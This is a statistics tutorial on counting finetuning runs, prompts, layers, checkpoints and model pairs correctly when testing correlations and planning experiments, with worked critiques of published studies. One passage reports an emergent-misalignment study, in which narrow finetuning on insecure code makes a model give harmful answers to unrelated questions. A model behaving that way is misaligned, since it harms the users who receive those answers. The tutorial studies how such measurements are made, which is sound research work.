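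Other data from the study also cast doubt on the original p-value of 0.017. The stored prompts for the first pass were identical in both versions, but the version with hidden lists had already found 20 defects after that pass, compared with 14 for the single-pass version. The second pass therefore can't explain six of the eight extra defects.

### Changing the test afterwards

Kwon switched tests after seeing the results, which could be criticized as *method shopping*, trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the preferred answer. Kwon replies that the comparison was preregistered and that the change only corrected a false assumption of independence. Kwon also reports both p-values, on the grounds that reporting only the corrected one would be method shopping. The new code reproduced the four original p-values, so the differences come from how clusters are treated.

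This is a good defence, mainly because the design nested repeats in files before there were any results. The change also removed Kwon's own significant findings. A researcher who moved from eight files to 24 reviews after getting p = 0.0625 could not make the same argument. Printing both p-values lets readers see the change, but it doesn't make the two equally credible. The original findings would not have been significant after a correction for four comparisons either, which raises the p-value of each finding to 0.068 even with 24 independent reviews.

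The corrected test flips signs, which assumes that two systems' results on a file could just as easily have been swapped. Kwon ran the systems at different times and kept only the last successful run for each repeat, and either choice could have favoured one system. Kwon argues that the non-significant results are safe because such bias could make the corrected p-values too small, but the same bias could also have hidden a real difference.

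*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies checks that decide whether to accept a program that a language model has repaired after a software update. The unit, chosen in advance, is a cluster of tasks based on the same documented change, and the analysis averages over the tasks in each cluster. The plan specified flipping the signs of whole clusters, using every combination of flips for up to 16 clusters and 200,000 random combinations for more. It also specified confidence intervals from a bootstrap of whole clusters.

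On 15 new clusters, a check with only typical inputs accepted 47.1% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, written from the release notes, reduced this to 6.1%. The 95% interval for the reduction was 23.8 to 58.9 percentage points, with p = 0.002 after correction for multiple tests. In a subset of four tasks with no safe repair, the rate fell from 19.2% to 5.0%, but p was 0.5. Four tasks form at most four clusters, so p could not have been below 0.125.

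Chen and colleagues disclose that they already knew the outcome for the 15 clusters when they froze their plan, so preregistration protected this result less than usual. They had, however, taken the test unchanged from an earlier study. They also found that their frozen code and text counted hypotheses differently when correcting for multiple tests. They reported the stricter p-values too, and none of their conclusions changed.

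## Layers, checkpoints, prompts and pairs: one run counted many times

In Kwon's study of code review, each file appeared three times in the original test. A finetuning run can appear far more often, because one finetuned model answers hundreds of prompts, has dozens of layers and a series of checkpoints, and forms a pair with every other model in the study. Each prompt, layer, checkpoint or pair can become a separate row in the data.

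| Rows in the spreadsheet | Symptom | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts or sampled answers | More prompts shrink the p-value without any new runs | Average over prompts within each run |
| Checkpoints | Two measures correlate because both drift during training | One summary or one slope per run |
| Layers | One result in 15 neighbouring layers counts as 15 results | A layer chosen in advance, or a test of the maximum |
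| Pairs of models | 20 models supply 190 observations | Shuffle models, or use standard errors for paired data |

### Prompts and sampled answers

Suppose each y in the invented dataset of 24 runs is an average over 50 prompts, and single scores scatter around their run's average with a standard deviation of 5. If an analyst enters every score separately, the dataset has 1,200 rows. The slope is still 0.371, but t rises from 2.42 to 7.9 and p falls below 10⁻¹⁴. The correlation drops to 0.22 because single scores are noisier than averages. A weak correlation with a tiny p-value is a common sign of this error. Averaging over prompts reduces the data to one row for each of the 24 runs. Averaging the runs within each rule set then leaves six rows and gives p = 0.32.

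Prompts are the right unit for a claim about one model's average score, but they can be clustered too. Miller gives a standard error for this case, which adds the covariances within clusters to the textbook variance:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, with 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. The design effects are about 9.3 and 1.2, so an analyst can't reuse a correction from another benchmark. To compare two models on the same questions, Miller applies the formula to the differences between their scores.

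Several sampled answers to one question also form a cluster, so extra answers, like extra seeds, soon add little. In Miller's example, answers are either right or wrong, and the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Sampling more answers per question can then cut the variance of the average score by at most two thirds.

How prompts should be clustered depends on what could have been different in another version of the test. For five variants of a small model, Yang and Chen estimated how strongly the variants' average scores on two tests would correlate across new versions of the tests. The median correlation was 0.46 when they resampled single questions, but 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects of the general knowledge test, because a subject that is hard for one variant is usually hard for the others.

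*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) treats prompts, rather than answers, as the independent units. Emergent misalignment occurs when finetuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Across three finetuning seeds, 27.7% of 2,100 answers were misaligned, with a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the answers as independent would narrow the interval to 25.8% to 29.6%. The wider interval is about what 175 independent answers would give. Eight of the 83 prompts supplied 1,200 of the answers, which helps explain why the two intervals differ so much.

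Even the wider interval mainly reflects the choice of prompts. If R runs each give K answers to the same P prompts, the variance of the overall average is

σ²(run)/R + σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(run × prompt)/(RP) + σ²(answer)/(RPK)

More prompts shrink every term except the first, which depends only on the number of runs. An extremely precise score for one model therefore provides no information about how much the next run will differ. (In a correlation across runs that all answer the same prompts, the second term drops out, because an easy prompt raises every run's score equally.)

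Another of Nadaf's results shows that a tiny p-value over prompts doesn't guarantee that trained models will differ in the same direction. For 75 prompts, Nadaf calculated how far the first training step would push the base model toward a misaligned answer. The push was stronger for insecure code than for the same code presented as teaching material in 69% of prompts, with p = 10⁻⁴, the lowest value the test could give. But after 375 training steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version. These rates come from only eight questions, so they don't establish that the effect reversed.

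The first-step measure also correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far training later shifted the model's preference on each prompt. This correlation is across prompts, so it shows which prompts are easy to shift, but researchers would need a correlation across runs to predict which runs become misaligned.

Resampling prompts is still useful for testing a finding about one network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) did this for circuits, small sets of connections in a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. They resampled the input data 100 times for each of three language models and several tasks, and searched for the circuit again each time. The average overlap between two circuits, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either, was 0.561. If two circuits are the same size, this overlap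 means they share about 72% of their connections.

The overlap was 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. Both are higher than the 0.561 from bootstrap resamples, which is odd because two resamples should give averages that differ about as much as those from two new samples of the same size. Repeated inputs in the resamples may disturb the step that selects connections, or the new datasets may have been larger. Either way, 0.561 may exaggerate how much a circuit would change with new data. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable. A circuit that meets this threshold is stable across inputs for one set of weights, but another finetuning run could still have a different circuit.

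### Checkpoints and layers

Neighbouring checkpoints have almost the same weights, so their scores are nearly copies. If x and y both fluctuate around a constant level, and each has a correlation φ between neighbouring checkpoints, the effective number of checkpoints for testing their correlation is approximately

n_eff = n · (1 − φ²) / (1 + φ²)

With 60 checkpoints and φ = 0.9, n_eff is 6.3. Saving twice as many checkpoints from the same training run raises φ to about 0.95 and leaves n_eff at 6.3. The problem is worse if both scores have a trend, because any two quantities that drift steadily through training correlate strongly.

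Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, followed attention heads through nine training runs of video-generating models. Across eight checkpoints of one run, they correlated the heads' average concentration (how selectively a head attends to particular frames) with an error measure for the generated videos. The rank correlation was 0.405, with p = 0.327 from a permutation test. Both quantities drifted downward during training, so the checkpoints were not exchangeable and the correct p-value is probably higher.

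For most of their analysis, Ha and colleagues reduced each head's trajectory to a few numbers, including the change from the first checkpoint to the last. They selected heads whose concentration rose substantially, which gave 16 heads in one run of a 448-head model and 23 in another. Five head positions were selected in both runs, compared with 0.82 expected by chance (p = 0.0007).

That test treats all 448 positions as interchangeable, but heads in the same layer are related. Each run selected eight of the first layer's 16 heads, so chance would produce 8 × 8 / 16 = 4 matches there on average. All five matches were in that layer, which is not significantly more than four (p = 0.31). Ha and colleagues conclude that selected heads tend to appear in the first layer of every run, but not at particular positions within it.

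Layers of a language model are also alike because each one adds its output to a running total that the next layer reads, so a probe at layer 13 receives much of the same information as a probe at layer 12. If both scores correlate with behaviour, the second correlation mostly repeats the first. Researchers can choose one layer in advance or average the probe score over a fixed range of layers.

One summary per run is enough when the claim is about differences between runs and the researchers choose the summary before they see the correlation. The summary could be the final score, the average of the last few checkpoints or the training step at which the score first passes a threshold. Runs with the same rule set may still need to be averaged together. If the claim is about a relation within runs, such as behaviour changing when the probe score does, the analyst can fit one slope per run and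 test whether the average slope differs from zero. Each run still counts once, though shared drift can bias the slopes.

### Pairs of models

Some studies compare models in pairs, for instance to test whether models with similar activations also behave similarly. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but one unusual model affects n − 1 of them.

Suppose five of six models are alike, and the sixth differs from them in both activations and behaviour. Of the 15 pairs of models, the five that include the odd model are far apart on both measures and the other ten are close on both, so the correlation across pairs is 1. Shuffling the 15 behavioural distances freely reproduces this pattern in one of 3,003 arrangements, giving p = 0.0003. But the data contain only one coincidence, that the same model is odd on both measures, and with six models that happens by chance one time in six.

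The *Mantel test* gives the correct p-value of 0.17:

1. Put the activation distances in one table and the behavioural distances in another, with one row and one column per model.
2. Correlate the two tables across all pairs.
3. Shuffle the names of the models in one table, so that each model's row and column move together, and recompute the correlation.
4. Repeat many times and compute the p-value as in any other permutation test.

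The models must be exchangeable. If they were finetuned from several base models, the analyst should first remove differences between the base models, then shuffle names only among models that share a base.

Dependence between pairs also increases the variance of their average. If two pairs that share a model have correlation ρ, and pairs with no model in common are independent, the variance of the average over all pairs of n models is 1 + 2(n − 2)ρ times what it would be if every pair were independent. This factor is the design effect. Under these assumptions ρ can't exceed 0.5, so for 20 models the factor can reach 19, at which point the 190 pairs are worth only ten independent ones.

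*Dyadic cluster-robust standard errors* extend the sandwich method to pairs. They use the products of residuals for any two pairs that share a model and set all other products to zero. With 20 models, each pair shares a model with 36 of the other 189 pairs.

Yang and Chen faced this problem with their 20 variants of Qwen2.5-7B, because each variant appears in 19 of the 190 pairs. They regressed the correlation between two variants' answers on the differences in how the variants were trained, and estimated the uncertainty in several ways.

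| Difference in training | Change in correlation | 95% interval, resampling questions | Range when leaving out one variant | p, shuffling variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data mixture | +0.0100 | 0.0088 to 0.0113 | 0.0088 to 0.0127 | 0.0005 |
| Only the seed differs | −0.0108 | −0.0126 to −0.0088 | −0.0130 to −0.0084 | 0.029 |
| Different adapter size | −0.0218 | −0.0236 to −0.0200 | −0.0252 to −0.0194 | 0.0005 |
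| 1,500 more steps apart | +0.0030 | 0.0010 to 0.0051 | 0.0013 to 0.0045 | 0.573 |

The last column comes from an extension of the Mantel test to several predictors. It removes the part of one predictor that the others explain, then shuffles the variants' names in the remainder. With 2,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0005.

Yang and Chen left out the naive standard errors because they considered them unusable, so the study doesn't directly compare intervals before and after correction. But for the number of training steps, the interval lies above zero when they resample questions and keep the 20 variants fixed, while shuffling the variants gives p = 0.573. The data show the pattern in these variants but provide almost no evidence that it would recur in new ones. The result for seeds is also uncertain, since correcting for four factors raises p from 0.029 to 0.12.

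### Many tests at once

Dependence between observations makes a single p-value wrong. Correcting for several factors addresses a separate problem, which is that the smallest of many p-values is likely to be small by chance even if each one is correct. If a researcher tests 24 independent layers at the 5% level and none has an effect, the probability of at least one significant result is 71%.

Correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix p-values that wrongly treat runs as independent. A *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for 24 layers it lowers 0.05 to 0.0021. If the four runs in each rule set share one probe score and the ICC is 0.85, a test that treats the runs as independent would still give p-values below 0.0021 in about 10% of layers with no effect. The analyst needs valid p-values first, and then a correction for the number of tests.

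Some corrections limit the probability of even one false positive. Others limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. For m tests, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with a threshold:

- **Holm** uses α / (m − k + 1) and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. It limits the probability of any false positive, whatever the dependence between tests, and always finds at least as much as Bonferroni.
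- **Benjamini–Hochberg** uses kα / m, finds the largest k that meets its threshold, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. It limits the false discovery rate if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain way.
- **Benjamini–Yekutieli** divides the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, and is valid under any dependence.

Here are the thresholds for five invented p-values, with α = 0.05:

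| p-value | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0044 |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.0200 | 0.0088 |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.0300 | 0.0131 |
| 0.038 | 0.0250 | 0.0400 | 0.0175 |
| 0.300 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0219 |
| Significant results | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Holm is a sensible choice for a few planned hypotheses. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search through hundreds of heads, where a few false positives are acceptable.

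Unlike those three, a *maximum-statistic permutation test* uses the actual correlation between layers. The analyst shuffles the behavioural averages among rule sets, correlates the same shuffled averages with every layer's probe scores, and records only the strongest correlation. After many shuffles, a layer's adjusted p-value is the share of these maxima at least as strong as its real correlation. If the layers are nearly identical, the maximum is hardly larger than any single layer's correlation in the same shuffle, so the correction is small.

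Yang and Chen calculated how much such correlation matters when a developer privately tests 27 variants of a model and publishes the best. The same mathematics applies to 27 layers. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the threshold is 1.64 for a single test, and Bonferroni raises it to 2.90 for 27. If the 27 test statistics correlate with each other at 0.56, the threshold falls to 2.68. At a correlation of 0.86 it falls to 2.31, the same as for about five independent tests.

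Ha and colleagues' main rule for selecting heads combined Benjamini–Hochberg with a minimum rise in concentration of 0.1. They repeated the selection with Benjamini–Yekutieli because heads in one network share training batches and inputs.

| Run | Heads | Benjamini–Hochberg alone | With minimum rise | Benjamini–Yekutieli with minimum rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760M, run A | 448 | 232 | 16 | 12 |
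| 760M, run B | 448 | 226 | 23 | 14 |
| 1.03B, run A | 588 | 369 | 75 | 33 |
| 1.03B, run B | 588 | 496 | 26 | 20 |

The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure removed about a quarter of the selected heads in two of the runs, 39% in another and 56% in the fourth. The overlap between runs remained above chance. Requiring a minimum rise had a much larger effect than the choice of procedure, since Benjamini–Hochberg alone kept more than half of all heads. Ha and colleagues also suspect that their original p-values are too small, because the null model handles unevenly spaced checkpoints poorly, and Benjamini–Yekutieli can't correct for that.

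A correction for many tests also can't fix a null hypothesis that is too easy to reject. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish because it didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The paper reproduces the error with an untrained BERT model whose weights are random. Across 300 film reviews, many components of the model's activations correlated at p < 0.05 with whether the review was positive. The correlations were weak and, according to the paper, unlikely to survive a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

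A probe on the same random network also predicted the sentiment with nontrivial accuracy, which is possible because random weights still carry information about the words in a review. The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with many randomized copies instead of with chance. For probes, this comparison eliminated some findings and made the remaining effects much smaller. Twenty randomized networks are enough to reach the 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. Each random network counts once, no matter how many of its layers the researchers probe.

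Randomized copies of the base model could serve as another negative control for a correlation across finetuning runs. If probe scores from those copies predict the finetuned models' behaviour as well as the real probe scores do, the correlation doesn't depend on anything the base model learned in pretraining.

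## Planning the runs and reporting the correlation

An analyst who corrects a p-value after training often finds the study was too small to answer its question. Researchers can avoid this by deciding before training how to divide the budget among rule sets, seeds and base models.

### How many seeds to train per rule set

For each new rule set, someone has to write the rule, generate the documents and check them before training starts. If this work costs S and one finetuning run costs R, a study with k rule sets and m seeds per rule set costs k(S + mR).

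If all runs on a rule set share one probe score, the variance of the slope is proportional to the design effect divided by the number of runs. This equals [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] / k, where ρ is the ICC of the residuals. A fixed budget pays for budget / (S + mR) rule sets, so the variance is proportional to

(S + mR) · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] = Sρ + R(1 − ρ) + mRρ + S(1 − ρ)/m

Only the last two terms depend on m. One grows with m and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

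m = √[(S / R) · (1 − ρ) / ρ]

The invented dataset of 24 runs has a residual ICC of 0.845. If a rule set costs ten times as much as a run, the best number of seeds per rule set is √(10 × 0.155 / 0.845) = 1.4. One seed and two seeds give almost the same precision for the money. Reaching the same precision with four seeds per rule set, as in the invented study, costs 12% more than with one.

| Cost of a rule set, in runs | Best m at ICC 0.2 | At ICC 0.5 | At ICC 0.845 |
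|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 (train one) |
| 10 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 4.3 |

Two seeds per rule set are usually better than one when the costs are this close, because you can't estimate the ICC with only one seed per rule set. Training a second seed on only some of the rule sets is cheaper.

The formula doesn't apply if the researchers probe every finetuned model and make a claim about runs on the same rule set. Each extra seed then adds a new pair of measurements, so more seeds are worth the money.

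### How many rule sets to train on

*Power* is the probability that a study finds a significant result when the effect is real. For a correlation, the usual calculation uses Fisher's transformation, z(r) = ½ · ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(k − 3) with k units. For 80% power at the 5% level, z(r) must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero, so

k = [2.80 / z(r)]² + 3

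A true correlation of 0.49 has z = 0.536, and k is about 30. The units are rule sets, and extra seeds hardly change the number. If the variances are those estimated from the invented dataset, the requirements are:

| Seeds per rule set | True correlation of the averages | Rule sets needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 34 | 34 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 31 | 62 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 30 | 120 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 29 | – |

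A study that trains four seeds on each of eight rule sets has a power of about one in four. With six rule sets, the power is about one in six. A researcher might still plan such a study after mistakenly counting each run as an independent unit, because that count would lead them to conclude that 30 runs are enough.

Low power also distorts significant results. With six rule sets, only a correlation above 0.811 is significant, so every significant estimate of a true correlation of 0.49 is too high by at least 0.32. In *The worst of both worlds*, a comparison of errors in psychology and machine learning, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) call studies "dead on arrival" when the standard error is large relative to any plausible effect. With six rule sets, the standard error of z is 0.577, which is larger than the effect.

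### Spending on base models

For a claim about new base models, the variation between them limits precision. Take the earlier example in which slopes vary between base models with a standard deviation of 0.3, and again ignore rule sets. Here are two ways to use 120 runs:

| Design | Standard error of the average slope | Smallest significant slope |
|---|---|---|
| 4 base models, 30 runs each | 0.157 | 0.50 |
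| 10 base models, 12 runs each | 0.105 | 0.24 |

The second design is better because more base models reduce the standard error and raise the degrees of freedom from three to nine. Open base models are free to download, and the rule sets and code already exist, so the extra work is mainly finding training settings that suit each model.

A team that can afford only one base model should spend the money on rule sets and limit the claim to that model. Repeating the runs on a second base model is a useful check, but it can refute a general claim more easily than support it. If a well-powered repeat shows no correlation, or a reversed one, the claim doesn't hold for base models in general. A correlation with the same sign is weak support, because two signs would agree half the time by chance.

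### What extra seeds do buy

Averaging over more seeds makes each score less noisy. Noise weakens a correlation, an effect called *attenuation*. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variance between units that would reappear in a repeat with new seeds:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

For a single seed, the reliability is the ICC of the raw scores. If that is ρ₁, the average of K seeds has the reliability given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

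ρ_K = K·ρ₁ / [1 + (K − 1)·ρ₁]

In the invented dataset, one seed has a reliability of 0.85 and the average of four has 0.96, so attenuation is slight. Attenuation matters much more for a noisy behaviour. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, the probe score is exact and one seed has a reliability of only 0.3. The expected correlation is then 0.33 with one seed and 0.48 with four, which reduces the number of rule sets needed for 80% power from 70 to 32. The extra seeds are therefore well worth running if rule sets are hard to produce.

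In 1904, Spearman proposed correcting for attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For the six rule-set averages, this changes the correlation from 0.49 to 0.50 if the probe score is exact. The corrected value estimates how strong the relation would be without noise, but it is not stronger evidence of a relation, because the division increases the standard error along with the estimate. The test should therefore use the uncorrected correlation.

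Spearman's correction fails badly when a reliability is small and poorly estimated. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) applied it to two scores for how hard an image is to learn. One measures the size of a classifier's error early in training, and the other measures how much its confidence in the right answer fluctuates. For each of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 image collection, they averaged each score over two training seeds and correlated the averages across about 500 images. The correction gave impossible correlations, above 1 or below −1, in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

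The result exceeds 1 whenever the observed correlation is larger than the square root of the product of the reliabilities, and some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative. Shared noise probably also contributed, since both scores came from the same training runs. Li and Ni found that the errors in the two scores correlate at 0.28, and in their simulation an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimate by 0.15.

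Li and Ni prove that, under mild conditions, the correction's expected squared error is still infinite when the correlation and the reliabilities are estimated from separate seeds, because an estimated reliability can still fall just above zero. They propose correcting only if both reliabilities differ significantly from zero, and then dividing by the upper end of each one's confidence interval. In simulations with 500 units, this rule reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 units and a reliability of 0.2, it led to no correction in 87% of simulations and did no better than never correcting.

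Most finetuning studies have fewer than 50 rule sets, which is too few to estimate reliability well. A large correction would depend on that estimate, so these studies should usually report the observed correlation and the reliabilities side by side.

Taking the two scores from separate seeds solves the problem of shared noise. On all 50,000 training images, Li and Ni took one score from one seed and the other score from another, estimated the reliabilities from two more seeds, and corrected the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. Researchers who probe every finetuned model can do the same for a claim about rule sets, taking the probe score from half of the seeds and the behavioural score from the rest. A claim about which *run* will misbehave is about the variation that both scores share within a run, so the analysis should keep that variation.

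### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a correlation across finetuning runs:

1. The number of base models, rule sets, seeds per rule set and runs, including any runs that failed or that the researchers excluded.
2. Everything the runs share, such as the base model, the training documents, the seed numbers and the test prompts.
3. The unit of analysis, with the reason for it and the population that the claim covers. Hullman and colleagues note that psychologists often leave this population unspecified, which makes it unclear what a study has found.
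4. The correlation or slope with its 95% interval, both calculated at that unit.
5. The corrected p-value, the method, and the degrees of freedom or the number of possible permutations. If there were several tests, the correction should cover all of them, including any that the paper leaves out.
6. The between-group and within-group correlations, each with its own count.
7. The range of estimates from leaving out one cluster at a time, and the cluster that matters most.
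8. What the researchers decided before seeing the data, including the layer, the probe, the behavioural score, the exclusions and the test. Hullman and colleagues warn that analysts who make such choices afterwards can bias a result without noticing that they are doing anything improper.

A correlation across runs should be reported with a count for every level in the first item of the list. A single n is enough for a claim about two particular models, where it counts the questions. For example, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents software that turns a table of benchmark answers into a sentence with the difference between two models, its interval, a p-value and n = 1,319.

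Researchers can't always correct for every kind of dependence, but they can disclose what they left out. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models' activations with brain recordings, warns that correlations across the twelve blocks of one model "are not twelve independent replications". Szablewski and colleagues give a similar warning about one of their tools, in which a language model describes the activations of a finetuned model and an investigator model then guesses the quirk. They collect 240 guesses per model, each based on descriptions from five of the same 20 prompts, so every prompt contributes to about 60 guesses. They state that their intervals ignore this reuse, the dependence between verdicts and the choice of the best layer.

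### A poor and a good results paragraph

The 24-run dataset could appear in a paper like this:

> Across 24 finetuned models, probe score significantly predicted behaviour (r = 0.46, p = 0.024). Models learn a rule better when the base model already represents it linearly.

The arithmetic is right, but nothing tells the reader that there are only six probe scores. The second sentence also makes a causal claim about models in general from one base model and an observed correlation. Here is a better version:

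> We finetuned one base model on six rule sets with four seeds each (24 runs, none excluded). We measured the probe score once per rule set, before finetuning, so the rule set is our unit of analysis (n = 6). Behavioural scores averaged over seeds correlated with probe scores at r = 0.49 (95% interval −0.53 to 0.93; p = 0.33, from all 720 permutations of the rule sets). Leaving out one rule set at a time gave correlations from 0.23 (without F) to 0.62 (without B or E). The probe score doesn't vary within rule sets, so we can't compute a within-group correlation. The residual ICC was 0.85, so more seeds per rule set would have added little. We chose the probe, its layer, the behavioural score and the test before training. The data don't show whether probe scores predict behaviour on new rule sets, and we have not tested other base models.

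The interval is the most important part of this paragraph. It runs from a moderate negative correlation to a nearly perfect positive one, so readers can see from it that p = 0.33 is not evidence that the probe score is irrelevant.

### Checking a published correlation

Readers rarely have the data for each run, but they can often estimate a corrected p-value from the published counts:

1. Find the number of runs n, the number of clusters G and the size m_g of each cluster.
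2. Choose a range of values for ρx·ρe, the product of the ICCs of the predictor and the errors. The worst case is 1, where all runs in a cluster are copies of each other.
3. Compute n_eff = n / [1 + (Σm_g²/n − 1) · ρx·ρe].
4. Compute t = |r| · √[(n_eff − 2) / (1 − r²)] and compare it with a t-distribution on G − 2 degrees of freedom.

The result is rough, since the method assumes the same slope in every cluster and can't detect a confounder.

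Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, is a suitable test case. The paper examines 52 pretrained image classifiers from 13 architecture families. For each network, Yadav measured the *effective dimension* of the activations, roughly the number of directions in which they vary substantially. *Total compression* is the logarithm of the effective dimension in the last layer divided by that in the first. It correlated at −0.65 with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, so networks that reduced the dimension more were more accurate. Yadav gives p < 10⁻⁶, which treats the 52 networks as independent. (The exact value is about 2 × 10⁻⁷.)

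The families contain between two and eight networks, and Σm_g²/n is 4.5. Accuracy is strongly clustered by family. For example, both SqueezeNets score about 58%, and the four ConvNeXts score 82.5% to 85.8%. If we estimate the spread within each family from its published range, the ICC for accuracy is roughly 0.8. Yadav doesn't give the compression of each network, so the ICC of the predictor is unknown.

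Thirteen families may also be too many. Wide ResNet and ResNeXt are variants of ResNet, both versions of EfficientNet use a building block from MobileNet, and ViT and Swin are both transformers. Merging these related families leaves eight groups, the largest with 14 networks.

| ρx·ρe | n_eff, 13 families | p | n_eff, 8 lineages | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 27.6 | 0.001 | 17.4 | 0.015 |
| 0.50 | 18.8 | 0.005 | 10.4 | 0.05 |
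| 0.75 | 14.2 | 0.01 | 7.5 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 0.02 | 5.8 | 0.15 |

The correlation remains significant after clustering by family, even in the worst case, but not reliably after clustering by lineage. Either way, the evidence is thousands of times weaker than the published p-value suggests. The correlation was −0.64 on a second image collection, but that doesn't count as a replication because it came from the same 52 networks.

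A corrected p-value also does not explain why the two measures correlate. The most accurate families are mostly recent, and their developers changed the training methods along with the architecture. Controlling for the number of parameters strengthened the correlation to −0.71, but Yadav did not control for the training method. A within-family correlation would be more informative, and Yadav could compute it from the existing data.

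Two other results in the paper are less secure. Yadav added noise to networks' activations and found a correlation of −0.94 between the change in effective dimension and the change in accuracy (p < 10⁻⁹). The 21 measurements come from only three networks. One lost up to 75.7 points of accuracy and the other two at most 1.7, so a single network largely determines the correlation. The noise also changes both measures directly, so the experiment can't show that dimension affects accuracy.

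Yadav reports a correlation of 0.69 between compression and the effective dimension of the last layer across 15 language models, but the values printed for those models give 0.93. The formula for compression includes the last layer's dimension, so we would expect some correlation whatever the models had learned.

The same calculation helps with papers that mark significance only with asterisks. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with four learning rates, four weight decays (a setting that keeps weights small) and three seeds, so each architecture and optimizer had 48 networks but only 16 settings. They correlated geometric measures with how well the networks' features transferred to new classes, and took p-values from ordinary regression. If a correlation uses all 48 networks, any value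 above about 0.53 gets their highest significance mark, p ≤ 0.0001. If the three seeds in each setting gave identical results, a correlation of 0.53 would have p = 0.03.

Chandrahas used even less information to retest a published table of nine models' accuracy on MMLU. Chandrahas reconstructed right and wrong answers from the percentages and the number of questions (14,042), then compared all 36 pairs of models. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction. Chandrahas considers three an upper limit, because a test on the real answers could compare the models question by question. That argument assumes the questions are independent, and clustering by subject could make more of the gaps non-significant.

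### Whether to report a p-value at all

Some statisticians would drop p-values and instead report effect sizes, intervals and replications on new base models. Their argument is especially strong here because the analyses of the 24 runs gave p-values from 0.02 to 0.33 depending on the unit and the method, and a reader can't tell which choices the analyst made after seeing the results. Also, with three or four base models, a permutation p-value can't fall below 0.05, however consistent the models are.

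P-values also make it easy to treat a non-significant correlation as zero. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares how easily people can interpret six vision models with how well the models perform. One measure of interpretability correlated at −0.60 with ImageNet accuracy (p = 0.21), and the paper concludes that performance "does not predict interpretability". But with six models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.95 to 0.44, so the study can't distinguish a strong negative relation from none. Reporting the interval would have made that obvious.

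Replication tests a general claim directly. In Yadav's results, a higher effective dimension in the last layer went with higher accuracy across the 52 image classifiers (r = 0.50), but with lower accuracy across eight language models finetuned to classify film reviews (r = −0.96). Nobody could have predicted that reversal from the image classifiers' p-value, however small it was.

One reason to keep p-values is that confidence intervals depend on the same assumptions. An analyst who drops the p-value from the poor paragraph and reports an interval that treats the 24 runs as independent gets 0.07 to 0.73, which excludes zero and is just as misleading. Reporting only the effect size is worse, because with six rule sets and no true relation, about a third of studies would find a correlation of at least 0.49 in either direction. With a p-value computed across rule sets, readers can see how easily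 chance could produce such a correlation.

The choice of unit matters in replications too. Chou and colleagues used the pattern from their small classifiers to predict which of two published sets of weights for a larger network would transfer better. Across 14 architectures and nine datasets, 92 of 126 predictions were right, which would give p < 10⁻⁶ if the predictions were independent. The rule was right on most datasets for 12 of the 14 architectures, and a sign test that counts each architecture once gives p = 0.013. But eight of the 14 are versions of one design, RegNet. When architectures are grouped into families, the rule worked for four of five and failed for ViT, which gives p = 0.38.

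The comparison also needs a baseline, because neither a p-value nor a success rate provides one. In 13 of the 14 architectures, the rule favoured the older weights. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 cases, so the geometric measures added seven correct predictions.

It is better to report the estimate and its interval first and treat the p-value as secondary. A p-value is worth adding when the researchers planned the test and have enough units for it to reach significance. If the budget allows either more seeds or another base model, it should go to the base model.
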